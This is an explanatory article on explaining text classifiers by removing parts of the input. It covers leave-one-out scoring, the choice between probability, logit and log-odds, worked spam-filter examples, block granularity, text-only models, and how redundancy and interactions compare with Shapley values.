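# Explaining text classifiers by removing parts of the input: how the method works, how faithful it is, and what it does for user trust

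## Text classifiers and saliency explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, known as classes or labels. Spam filters are a familiar example. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, lists other uses, such as rating the urgency of a support ticket from 1 to 5 or checking whether a chatbot's reply is safe to display. Most current classifiers are neural networks with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the classifier marked a particular email as spam.

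One way to find out is to remove a word, a sentence or a paragraph from the email, run the classifier again, and record how much its score changes. If the score changes a lot, the missing part presumably mattered. Software usually shows the results as coloured highlights over the text, stronger where the score changed more. The procedure is easy to carry out, but the resulting numbers are much harder to interpret, and their meaning depends partly on what "the score" is.

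### From text to probability

A neural network works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google language model of the same name, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. GPT-5 has about 200,000, according to the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*. In the post's example, "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. An explanation that scores tokens can therefore highlight only part of a word.

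BERT is an encoder, a model that processes the whole text at once and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on all the tokens around it. To make it a classifier, Devlin and colleagues put a special token at the start of every input and use that token's final vector as a summary of the text. They then add one layer of weights that turns the summary into one number per class. In the smaller version of BERT, the summary vector has 768 entries, so a two-class task adds only 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million. They then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting all the weights, old and new, on examples that people have labelled. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single Google cloud processor for each task in the paper.

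The number that comes out for each class is a logit. It can be positive or negative and has no natural scale. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a spam filter gives an email a logit of 2.0 for "spam" and 0.5 for "not spam". Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, the probability of spam is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82. With two classes only the difference between the logits matters, here $d = 1.5$, and the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function:

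$$p = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The expression on the right is the log-odds of spam, so with two classes, the log-odds equal the difference between the logits.

It matters which of these quantities an explanation tracks. If the "not spam" logit falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability of spam rises from 0.82 to 0.92, although the "spam" logit has not changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for the image that a network would score highest for a given class. They maximised the logit because the probability can be raised merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, also explain the logit of one class when there are several classes. Probabilities also change less near 0 and 1 for the same change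 in log-odds. A drop of 1 in the log-odds takes the email above from 0.82 to 0.62, but it takes an email that starts at log-odds of 6 only from 0.998 to 0.993.

A large language model can also classify text, with no new layer and no fine-tuning. The developer writes a prompt that lists the labels and asks for one of them. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, so it is already a classifier whose classes are tokens. In the Krusty Krab example, the token "No" gets a log probability of −1.02, which is a probability of about 36%. When a label is a single token, its log probability can serve as the score to explain.

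*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* reports that GPT-5 and Claude do not give users log probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini give them only for the few most likely tokens. If a model returns only the word "spam", removing a sentence gives a very coarse measure of its influence, because the label either changes or the removal seems to do nothing.

Fine-tuned encoders and prompted large language models are both used to classify text, so experiments on small encoders are still relevant. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four English benchmarks. The encoders were competitive and often more accurate, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat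 a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but most did worse than one on genre and topic. Neither comparison covers the models of late 2026, so the accuracy figures may be out of date.

### One decision, or the model in general

A saliency explanation scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one decision. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) gives the example of a film review that a neural network wrongly labelled positive. The reviewer praises Steve Martin as a comedian, then complains that none of his talent made it into the film. "Funniest" and "hilarious" were among the words that counted most towards "positive", and "disappointment" was among those that counted most against it. The network probably responded to the praise for Martin but did not account for its role in setting up the complaint.

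These scores describe only how this network treats this review, and it may treat "hilarious" differently elsewhere. Logistic regression, an older kind of classifier, in its simplest form gives each word one fixed weight and adds the weights up, so the list of weights completely describes how the model treats every review. A deep network has no such list, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

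Simonyan and colleagues produced two kinds of description of the same image classifier. One method generates an artificial picture that maximises a class's score, which gives an idea of what the network responds to in that class generally. The other ranks the pixels of a particular photograph by their influence on the score. Researchers call the first kind of description global and the second, which includes saliency explanations, local.

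Saliency explanations also give fairly little information. Bastings and Filippova (2020) favour saliency methods in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, but concede that a set of per-token weights is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". The highlights on the Steve Martin review show which words pushed the prediction in which direction, but not how the network combined them, which is where it made its mistake. Sarpong and Commey add that every such score depends on a comparison, since a word can only matter relative to a version of the text without it, and somebody has to choose that version.

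### Gradients, attention and perturbation

Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if the vector that represents a word changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the answer for every token. Bastings and Filippova point out that this measures how sensitive the network is at that position, which is not quite the same as the word's contribution. Multiplying the gradient by the word's own vector gives an estimate of the contribution. Gradients can also shrink to almost nothing when a well-trained network's output has levelled off, even if the word is important. Integrated gradients gets around this by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs that run from a blank baseline to the real text. All of these methods require access to the inside of the model.

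Attention weights also come from inside the model. Each layer of BERT, or of a large language model, builds a new vector for each token as a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, and the attention weights are the weights in that mixture. The model computes them anyway, so they look like a convenient way to highlight important words. Bastings and Filippova argue against this use because the weights describe a single point in the computation, by which time the vector at a given position may already contain information from other words. They cite Jain and Wallace, who could often find a completely different set of attention weights that led to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this does not rule out attention as an explanation in every case, and most of that debate concerned small networks with older designs than BERT. In a modest recent test that supports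 the critics, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) combined the attention weights across the layers of DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, and found by inspection that they often highlighted punctuation and the special token at the start of the input, while words that carried the sentiment got less weight.

Perturbation methods treat the classifier as a sealed box: change the input, watch the output. If $f_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for the text $x$, the simplest version computes

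$$f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without part } i)$$

for each part $i$ in turn. A text with $n$ parts needs $n + 1$ runs of the classifier, which is a good deal slower than a single backward pass. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, belong to the same family but remove many different combinations of words. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the results, while SHAP shares out the credit by a rule from game theory. What perturbation has going for it is that it needs no access to the model's internals. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) makes the point for commercial language models, whose gradients and attention weights are out of reach behind the company's interface. An outsider can still edit the prompt and see what comes back.

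### From grey squares to missing words

Nguyen traces the practice of deleting a feature and measuring the change in probability to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008). The best-known early demonstration is in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies only on the surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position, a technique now known as occlusion.

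One test picture showed a Pomeranian and a ball. When a square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". With the square almost anywhere else, "pomeranian" remained the top label, so the network was using the dog. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the final classification was most sensitive to the wheel. Looking at the strongest feature would therefore have given a different answer from covering parts of the picture and measuring how the output changed.

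*A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) describes a method by Martens and Provost that applies the same idea to documents. It looks for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a document's class, so the reader gets a list of words instead of a score for each one. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) introduces an "omission score" for networks that match captions to images. The score measures how far the network's representation of a sentence shifts when one word is removed. When "baby" is removed from one caption, the network retrieves an image of a grown man lying on a bed. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applies erasure to sentiment classifiers, one word at a time.

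### Who uses the highlights

Saliency explanations are mostly for the people who build the classifiers. Bastings and Filippova observe that papers often fail to name the intended user, who usually turns out to be a model developer. Developers use the highlights to look for faults. In the Steve Martin case, the highlights suggest that the classifier has trouble with praise for something other than the film, and a developer could collect more reviews of that kind. Highlights can also expose a classifier that gets the right answers by relying on an accidental feature of its training data. Highlights can look strange and still serve these purposes, and a developer may well learn more from a strange one.

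Reviewers, by contrast, have to decide whether to accept the label on a particular document. A lawyer who uses a classifier to sort documents for a court case may have thousands of these decisions to make. Highlights could speed up the work by showing where to look, but they could also make a wrong label look well supported.

Much less research covers the people affected by a classifier's decisions, such as someone whose post a moderation filter has taken down. Nguyen mentions a 2000 study of film recommendations, in which Herlocker and colleagues found that explanations could make people more willing to accept the system. This finding does not show whether they were right to accept it, and a bad film recommendation harms a person less than a wrong decision about a job or a benefit claim would.

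Two questions matter to all of these users. The first is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that the highlighted words actually drove the decision. "Funniest" and "hilarious" are such plausible reasons for the Steve Martin review's label that most readers would probably accept them even if the network had reacted to something else. The second is whether seeing the highlights helps people find the fault or tell a right label from a wrong one.

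## Removing one block and measuring the change in score

Researchers call the simplest perturbation method, which removes one part of the text at a time, leave-one-out. The part can be a word, a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph, and "block" is a convenient name for whichever unit the user picks. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into $n$ blocks.
2. Run the classifier on the whole text. Note the class $c$ that it predicts and record the score for that class, $f_c(x)$.
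3. Remove block $i$ and leave the rest of the text as it was.
4. Run the classifier again and record the score for the same class, $f_c(x_{-i})$, even if the predicted label has changed. Put the block back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other block.
5. Subtract each new score from the original one.
6. Colour each block according to the result.

Step 5 gives the leave-one-out score of block $i$:

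$$s_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{-i})$$

Step 3 needs a rule for removing the block, called a removal operation. The simplest is to delete it, but other rules can give different scores.

Scoring a 1,000-word document word by word takes $n + 1 = 1{,}001$ runs. Each run covers nearly the whole document, so the classifier processes about a million words in total. A small encoder on a local machine can handle this in batches, but it is expensive with a large language model billed by the word.

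### A worked example

Suppose a spam filter scores a three-sentence email. Sentence A offers a prize, sentence B asks the reader to click a link, and sentence C mentions Thursday's staff meeting. The filter gives the full email log-odds of 3.0 in favour of spam.

| Text | Log-odds of spam | Leave-one-out score | Probability of spam | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full email | 3.0 | | 0.9526 | |
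| Without A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7311 | 0.222 |
| Without B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9241 | 0.028 |
| Without C | 3.6 | −0.6 | 0.9734 | −0.021 |

The prize offer did the most to make the email look like spam, and the link contributed a little. Sentence C, which mentions a staff meeting, has a negative score because the email looks more like spam without it. The other two sentences outweighed this evidence against the label. If the log-odds scores were computed for "not spam" instead, each would change sign but keep its size.

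A negative score is therefore informative, and a display needs a second colour for it. Some software drops negative scores. A method in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets them to zero and then divides the positive scores by their total. In the example, that would give A 80% of the credit, B 20% and C nothing, so a reader couldn't tell that the staff meeting had affected the filter's score.

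The three scores add up to 1.9, while the full email has log-odds of 3.0. The two numbers need not agree, because each score measures the effect of removing one block while the others stay in place. Methods such as LIME and Shapley values remove blocks in combination, so they can account for blocks that repeat or depend on one another.

### Probability, logit or log-odds

In the table, sentence C has a larger effect than B in log-odds (0.6 against 0.5) but a smaller one in probability (0.021 against 0.028), because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1.

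The distortion is much worse when the classifier is confident. Suppose another email starts with log-odds of 8 and removing a sentence lowers them to 6. The odds of spam fall from about 2,981 to 1 to about 403 to 1, but the probability only falls from 0.9997 to 0.9975, a change of about 0.002. Removing sentence A in the table also lowered the log-odds by 2, but it lowered the probability by about a hundred times as much.

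A user can reasonably ignore a fall of 0.002 if they only want to know whether the label is secure, but not if they want to know what the classifier relied on, because a highlight based on probability would leave the email almost blank. (If the software stretches its colours to fit the largest score, it will instead show tiny differences in full colour.) Switching to the logarithm of the probability doesn't help when the probability is close to 1, because the logarithm is then close to 0. In the example, it also falls by about 0.002.

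*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores words by how much removing them lowers the predicted label's probability. It compares two BERT-size encoders with four prompted large language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. After small edits to the texts, such as typing errors and deleted words, the top-scoring word changed in 47% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the language models. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the language models give more stable explanations, but ties could account for some of the difference. When several words tie for the top score, a fixed rule picks one, for example the leftmost. If a model's probability for its label is so high that no single removal measurably changes it, every word scores zero and the leftmost word ranks first both before and after the edit. The gap remains in cases where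 the label stayed the same, but that check would not detect ties.

A raw logit avoids the flattening but can mislead when there are several classes, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a classifier for support tickets gives logits of 4 for "billing", 1 for "technical" and 0 for "other". Removing the ticket's opening sentence lowers all three logits by 2, to 2, −1 and −2. The sentence therefore gets a score of 2.0, although the probability of "billing" has not changed.

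The remedy is to use a difference between logits, because the constant then cancels out. One choice is the predicted class minus the runner-up, with both classes fixed on the full text. In the ticket example that difference is 3 with the sentence and 3 without it, so the sentence scores zero, as it should. Another choice compares the predicted class with all the others together:

$$\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

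This is the log-odds of class $c$ against all other classes. The runner-up version suits a narrower question, such as why a ticket went to billing rather than technical support. Like a probability, a difference can also grow because a rival class lost support. This is usually acceptable when explaining a decision, because a sentence that rules out "technical" is part of why the classifier chose "billing".

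### Erasing words from film reviews

Li and colleagues used yet another quantity when they applied erasure to sentiment classifiers in 2016. Their data came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 11,855 sentences from film reviews in which people have labelled every phrase on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They compared a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the network keeps in memory, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. All three designs are older than BERT and read a sentence word by word. They picked the right one of the five labels for 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6% of whole sentences, respectively.

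For a sentence $e$ with correct label $c$, Li and colleagues define the loss $S(e,c) = -\log P(c)$, which is zero when the network is certain of the correct label and grows as the network becomes less sure of it. They print the importance of a word $w$ as the relative change in this loss when the word is gone, averaged over the examples that contain it. For a single example:

$$I(w) = \frac{S(e,c) - S(e,c,\neg w)}{S(e,c)}$$

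The formula that Li and colleagues print does not match their tables. Erasing a helpful word raises the loss, so the printed formula gives that word a negative score, but the tables give helpful words positive scores. The printed formula also can't produce a value above 1, because a loss is never negative, but "masterpiece" has a score of 104. Swapping the two terms in the numerator fixes both problems. The swapped formula can't go below −1, and the most negative score listed for the bidirectional LSTM is −0.90. The printed equation therefore almost certainly has its sign reversed, and a positive score in the tables means the word helped.

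Dividing by the original loss can make the score very large when the network is nearly certain of the correct label, because the loss is then close to zero. If erasing a word takes the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, the score is about 103. A fall from 0.60 to 0.21 is almost the same in proportion but gives a score of about 2. A word's average score can therefore depend heavily on a few sentences that the network classified correctly with near certainty.

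The highest-scoring words express strong sentiment, as one would hope. For the bidirectional LSTM they are "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44), and for the simple network "pathetic" (8.3), "dreadful" (6.2) and "brilliant" (5.6). The word "greatest" scores 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in the ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in the simple network. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the gates, which presumably help a network focus on words that carry sentiment. That may be right, but a network that is more confident on the reviews it gets right also has smaller losses to divide by, which alone would make its scores larger. The ranking of words within one network is therefore safer evidence than the comparison between networks.

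The negative scores are more interesting. Because the loss refers to the correct label, whatever the network predicted, a negative score marks a word that pulled the network away from the right answer. The worst was "revelatory", in a negative review that calls a film flat apart from one performance. Li and colleagues sort such cases into four patterns:

- The word describes the story and passes no judgement on the film, such as "shame" in a sentence about what the characters feel.
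- The context reverses the usual meaning, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
- The sentence is ironic or describes something that isn't happening, as in "i should be enjoying this".
- The reviewer concedes a point before making the opposite one, as in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort".

The Steve Martin review belongs to the last group. A developer needs the correct labels to find errors this way, but the six-step version of leave-one-out above works without them because it measures what supported the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right.

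Li and colleagues also erased one entry at a time from the vectors that represent words, by setting it to zero. With GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, a single entry dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, another entry became dominant. Removing both and retraining did not lower accuracy. A high leave-one-out score therefore shows that a particular trained network depends on a part of its input, but other parts may carry the same information.

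### Words, sentences or paragraphs

All the scores so far depend on the block boundaries chosen in step 1. Single-word blocks give the most detailed scores, but meaning often spans several words. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "made it worth it", in which no single word conveys the point. Deleting one word from such a phrase also tends to leave ungrammatical text.

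Highlighted sentences and paragraphs are easier to read than highlighted words, and scoring them takes fewer model runs. A 1,000-word document with 50 sentences takes 51 runs to score by sentence and 1,001 to score by word. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* argues for using sentences because they are the smallest units that express a complete thought. Google's *Prompt Engineering with Sequence Salience* is a tutorial for a tool that highlights parts of a prompt. The tool lets users switch between words, sentences and paragraphs because people tend to reason poorly about tokens. In one case from the tutorial, a language model recommends a quiche to a customer who can't eat eggs. Sentence-level highlights lead the developer to a faulty example in the prompt, in which a customer who dislikes onions is recommended onion soup. Correcting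 that example fixes the model's answer.

Google's tool computes gradients for the tokens and adds them up within each sentence. This method counts each word's effect separately, so it differs from removing the sentence, which measures the effect of losing all the words together.

Opposing effects within a large block can cancel out. In the sentence "The acting is superb but the plot is a mess", the first half might add 1.5 to the log-odds of "positive" and the second half might subtract 1.4. As a single block, the sentence would score close to zero and look irrelevant, although it contains the strongest evidence in the review for both sides.

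A user can also redraw the block boundaries by hand. In Boyle and colleagues' main example, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant whose only signature dish is steak tartare to a customer who doesn't like raw meat. With sentences as blocks, the two relevant sentences scored highest, but the user could not tell whether the decision depended on the steak tartare being the only signature dish. The user then split off phrases such as "only dish" and found that they scored highly too. (Their tool, CafGa, estimates Shapley values, but blocks can be chosen in the same way for leave-one-out.) In a small comparison, four experts chose explanations with hand-drawn blocks as the most helpful 64% of the time, ahead of two automatic methods. They were judging helpfulness, so the result is little evidence of which blocks describe the model most accurately.

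Coarse-to-fine splitting is meant to give word-level detail with fewer runs of the classifier. The software scores the paragraphs, splits the highest-scoring one into sentences, scores those, and splits the highest-scoring sentence into words, which it also scores. For a text of eight paragraphs, each with five sentences of 20 words, scoring all 800 words takes 801 runs, including one on the intact text. Coarse-to-fine splitting takes 1 + 8 + 5 + 20 = 34 runs.

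Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, turn this into a precise rule as part of a framework called MExGen. They rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\psi_i = 2\,\frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j} - 1$$

The software then splits a block if its rescaled score reaches a chosen threshold and is among the $k$ highest. In the spam example, A gets 1, B gets about −0.15 and C gets −1, so with a threshold of 0 the software would split only A. Because the strongest evidence against a label ranks last, it stays in large blocks. Ranking the blocks by the absolute value of their scores would avoid this.

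Leap, an AI interpretability company, uses a similar procedure with overlapping chunks in PIZZA, its open-source tool for explaining language models. If only a tenth of a long prompt matters, it needs far fewer calls than scoring every token. If every token matters and the settings are poor, it can need four times as many calls or more. Boyle and colleagues warn that coarse-to-fine splitting can miss important words in a block that did not score highest. The review sentence about acting and plot, for instance, would never be split, because its two halves cancel out.

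Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the computation in a different way, by estimating all $n$ results together from derivatives of the model in random directions. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of calls is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the length of the text. The guarantee requires the model to respond smoothly enough as parts of the text fade out, a condition that looked compatible with Llama-3.2-1B, the small language model they tested. The method also needs access to the model's internals.

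### Models that return only text

Leave-one-out requires a number to subtract. Where a language model reports token probabilities, Monteiro Paes and colleagues average their logarithms over an answer $y$ of $\ell$ tokens:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

After part of the text is removed, the formula measures how likely the model is to write its original answer, the one it gave for the full text. When the answer is a single token, this is the log probability of a class. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses the same average for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, to find which earlier steps led to a particular action.

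*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that standard leave-one-out is often impossible with commercial models because many of them return few or no token probabilities.

One solution is to query the model several times. CafGa requests ten responses to each altered text and checks each one against a rule, such as containing the word "no". The share that pass is an estimate of the probability. This works only if the model generates words with some randomness, since otherwise all ten responses will be the same.

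Ten responses give only a rough estimate. For the spam email, the fall of 0.222 for sentence A would have a standard error of about 0.16, and the fall of 0.028 for sentence B would be too small to distinguish from noise. Reducing the standard error for A to 0.02 would take about 600 responses for each version of the email. Noise affects CafGa less because it fits its scores to many altered texts, which averages out some of the noise, whereas plain leave-one-out has only one altered text per block. Log-odds are also a problem because they are infinite whenever all ten responses agree.

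The other solution is to measure how much the text of the answer has changed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns text into a number. One of theirs turns the original and new answers into vectors and measures the angle between them. Another is BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two answers by their BERT vectors. If the answer barely changes when a sentence is missing, the sentence gets a low score. PIZZA has a similar option, but Leap has to use vectors from the much older GPT-2 because it can't access those of the closed models. Scalarizers work best for long answers such as summaries. For one-word labels, repeated sampling is probably more useful.

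The text-only scores are a loose substitute for probabilities. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained the same summaries with BERTScore and with log probabilities, the two rankings of the blocks had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.47 in a question-answering task. The researchers recommend log probabilities where these are available. But in their survey of 88 people who work with language models, 57% thought the BERTScore highlights explained a summary better and 35% preferred the log-probability ones. Participants could judge only how the highlights looked next to the summary, so their preference doesn't show which version is more accurate.

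MExGen can run with leave-one-out or with cut-down versions of LIME and Shapley values that remove several blocks at once. To compare them, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring blocks until a fifth of the text was gone, measuring how much the output changed as they went. A higher score means the method found text that mattered more to the output. For news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, leave-one-out scored 13.1, the other two scored 13.6 and 13.8, and PartitionSHAP, an existing tool, scored 9.4. For questions answered by Llama-3-8B, leave-one-out scored 54.9, the other two 56.4 and 57.0, and PartitionSHAP 38.5. Leave-one-out did well for the simplest method, scoring close to the other two on both tasks. However, the test itself removes text, so it probably favours methods that do the same.

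They also asked language models to rank the parts of the input themselves. Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, did poorly, scoring 9.5 on one set of news articles where leave-one-out with log probabilities scored 18.9. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, did better. Its ranking scored 13.5 on another set of articles, the same as leave-one-out with a text-only scalarizer. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the advantage of removal over self-explanation may have shrunk further.

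### Coding accident reports

Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, apply leave-one-out to accident reports from American workplaces. Safety staff assign each report codes for the type of event, the source of the injury, the nature of the injury and the part of the body. Smetana and colleagues trained small networks to assign these codes from the written description, using a database of 102,922 reports. The networks run on a local computer, which helps construction firms with sensitive records and poor internet connections at their sites. The system is a prototype that industry partners have not yet tried in the field.

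To explain a code, the software removes each word in turn and records how far the predicted code's probability falls. It highlights the words for each code in a different colour. In the published example, a road-building machine hits a natural gas line and causes an explosion. "Natural gas line" and "explosion" account for the code for the source of the injury, and "third-degree" and "burns" account for the code for its nature. Smetana and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks actually read the report. One well-chosen example is weak evidence for that, because a classifier that only counted words would probably highlight "burns" too.

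The highlights could still save time for a person checking the codes. The source network chooses among 79 codes and is right 69% of the time. Smetana and colleagues describe a case where it might give probabilities of 0.40 to one type of equipment and 0.30 to another. A reviewer then needs to know which words favour the first code over the second, and the difference between the two logits would show this more directly than a fall in probability.

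A separate network predicts whether the accident involved an amputation. Its predictions would be hard to explain with the software's probability-based scores, because its average confidence is 0.99 and removing a word will often change the probability very little. The network predicted an amputation in 39 of 100 reports of fatal accidents from a different database, although the researchers had labelled none of them as an amputation. A developer who wanted to know which words caused those 39 errors would do better to measure the change in log-odds.

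## When blocks matter only in combination

Leave-one-out removes one block and keeps the rest. If two blocks carry the same evidence, or if one block means little without the other, its scores can be very misleading.

For example, a spam filter might label two emails as spam. Each contains two sentences, A and B, in otherwise harmless text. In the first email, A offers a prize and B repeats the offer at the end. Either is enough for the spam label. In the second, A says an account has been locked and B asks the reader to log in through a link. Honest companies send both kinds of sentence, and the filter reacts only when both appear. The table gives the log-odds of spam.

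| Sentences present | Repeated prize offer | Locked account and link |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −2 |
| A only | 3 | −2 |
| B only | 3 | −2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

The first email shows redundancy. Removing either A or B alone leaves the log-odds at 3, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. A display would leave both sentences unmarked, although deleting them together lowers the log-odds by 5 and reverses the label. The second email shows conjunction. Removing either sentence lowers the log-odds from 3 to −2, so each gets a score of 5. The scores add up to 10, but removing both sentences lowers the log-odds by only 5.

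Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes tests on documents with charts and page layouts, in which grey boxes hide a fact either in one place or everywhere it occurs. When only one copy is hidden, a model can still answer correctly by reading the other. The paper also examines a procedure for building such tests, which masks each element of a page in turn and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose evidence had no copy but only 37% of those whose evidence did. A test built this way contains too few questions with repeated evidence, so it probably makes single removals look more reliable than they are. The same problem occurs outside text. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that removing one agent at a time (leave-one-out) fails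 for a team of AI agents when every agent has an identical clone, because the clone does the missing agent's work.

Negation is a common reason that words matter only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the classifier's verdict from positive to negative. Methods that score words individually label both "never" and "fails" as positive, even though "fails" is negative on its own. Similarly, in the restaurant example from CafGa, steak tartare counts against the restaurant only because the customer dislikes raw meat.

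In a prompt for a large language model, almost everything else matters only in combination with the question. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* warns that removing the question disrupts the answer regardless of what evidence the prompt contains. Leave-one-out can therefore assign nearly all the importance to the question, which doesn't help someone who wants to know which document the model relied on.

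### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are blocks. Starting with none, we add the blocks one at a time in some order and record how much each one changes the score. A block's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

Two blocks have only two orders. In the prize email, whichever sentence comes first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5. In the locked-account email, the first sentence adds nothing and the second adds 5, so each again gets 2.5. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the blocks in the set $S$ are present, the general formula for $n$ blocks is

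$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all blocks. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the blocks in $S$ come before block $i$.

Shapley values always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between having all the blocks and having none. That difference is 5 in both emails, so the Shapley values correct the totals of 0 and 10 that leave-one-out gave. But the two emails now have identical scores, even though changing the label takes two deletions in the first and only one in the second. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes more generally that individual Shapley values cannot show whether features duplicate or complement each other.

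*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* treats splitting credit between near-duplicates as a fault. Its method credits a block only for what the model could not recover from the rest of the text, so copies get less credit and blocks with unique information get more. This makes sense for shortening a prompt, since a copy is safe to delete. It would be a poor choice for a lawyer asking why a classifier flagged a document, because the decisive sentence could get almost no credit if it appeared twice.

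### The interaction term

A second number can separate the two emails. The pairwise interaction term measures how far the joint effect of two blocks differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 − 2 = −5 for the prize email and 3 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 5 for the locked-account email. It would be zero if the blocks simply added their effects. If the text has other blocks, the interaction may depend on which of them are present. The usual solution, set out in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), is to average the interaction over all combinations of the other blocks. The paper treats a positive average as a sign that the two blocks complement each other and a negative one as a sign that they are redundant.

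A negative interaction term doesn't always mean that two blocks repeat the same evidence. Suppose a third email contains the same prize offer, A, and a note, B, explaining that the message is a sample scam for staff training. The log-odds of spam are 3 with A alone and −2 with B alone, with both blocks, or with neither. The interaction term is −2 − 3 + 2 − 2 = −5, the same as for the repeated prize offer, but here B cancels the evidence in A.

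Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, calls the cancelling case "gating" and tests whether explanation methods can tell it apart from redundancy. The tests used tables of data, with features such as age or body-mass index. Interaction values alone never distinguished gating from redundancy.

### Adding one block at a time

Running the procedure in reverse gives more information for little extra computation. This method, add-one-in, starts with no blocks, adds one, and records the change in score. The table compares it with the other measures for all three emails.

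| Email and sentence | Leave-one-out | Add-one-in | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prize: A | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Repeated prize: B | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Locked account: A | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Locked account: B | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Training sample: A | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Training sample: B | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |

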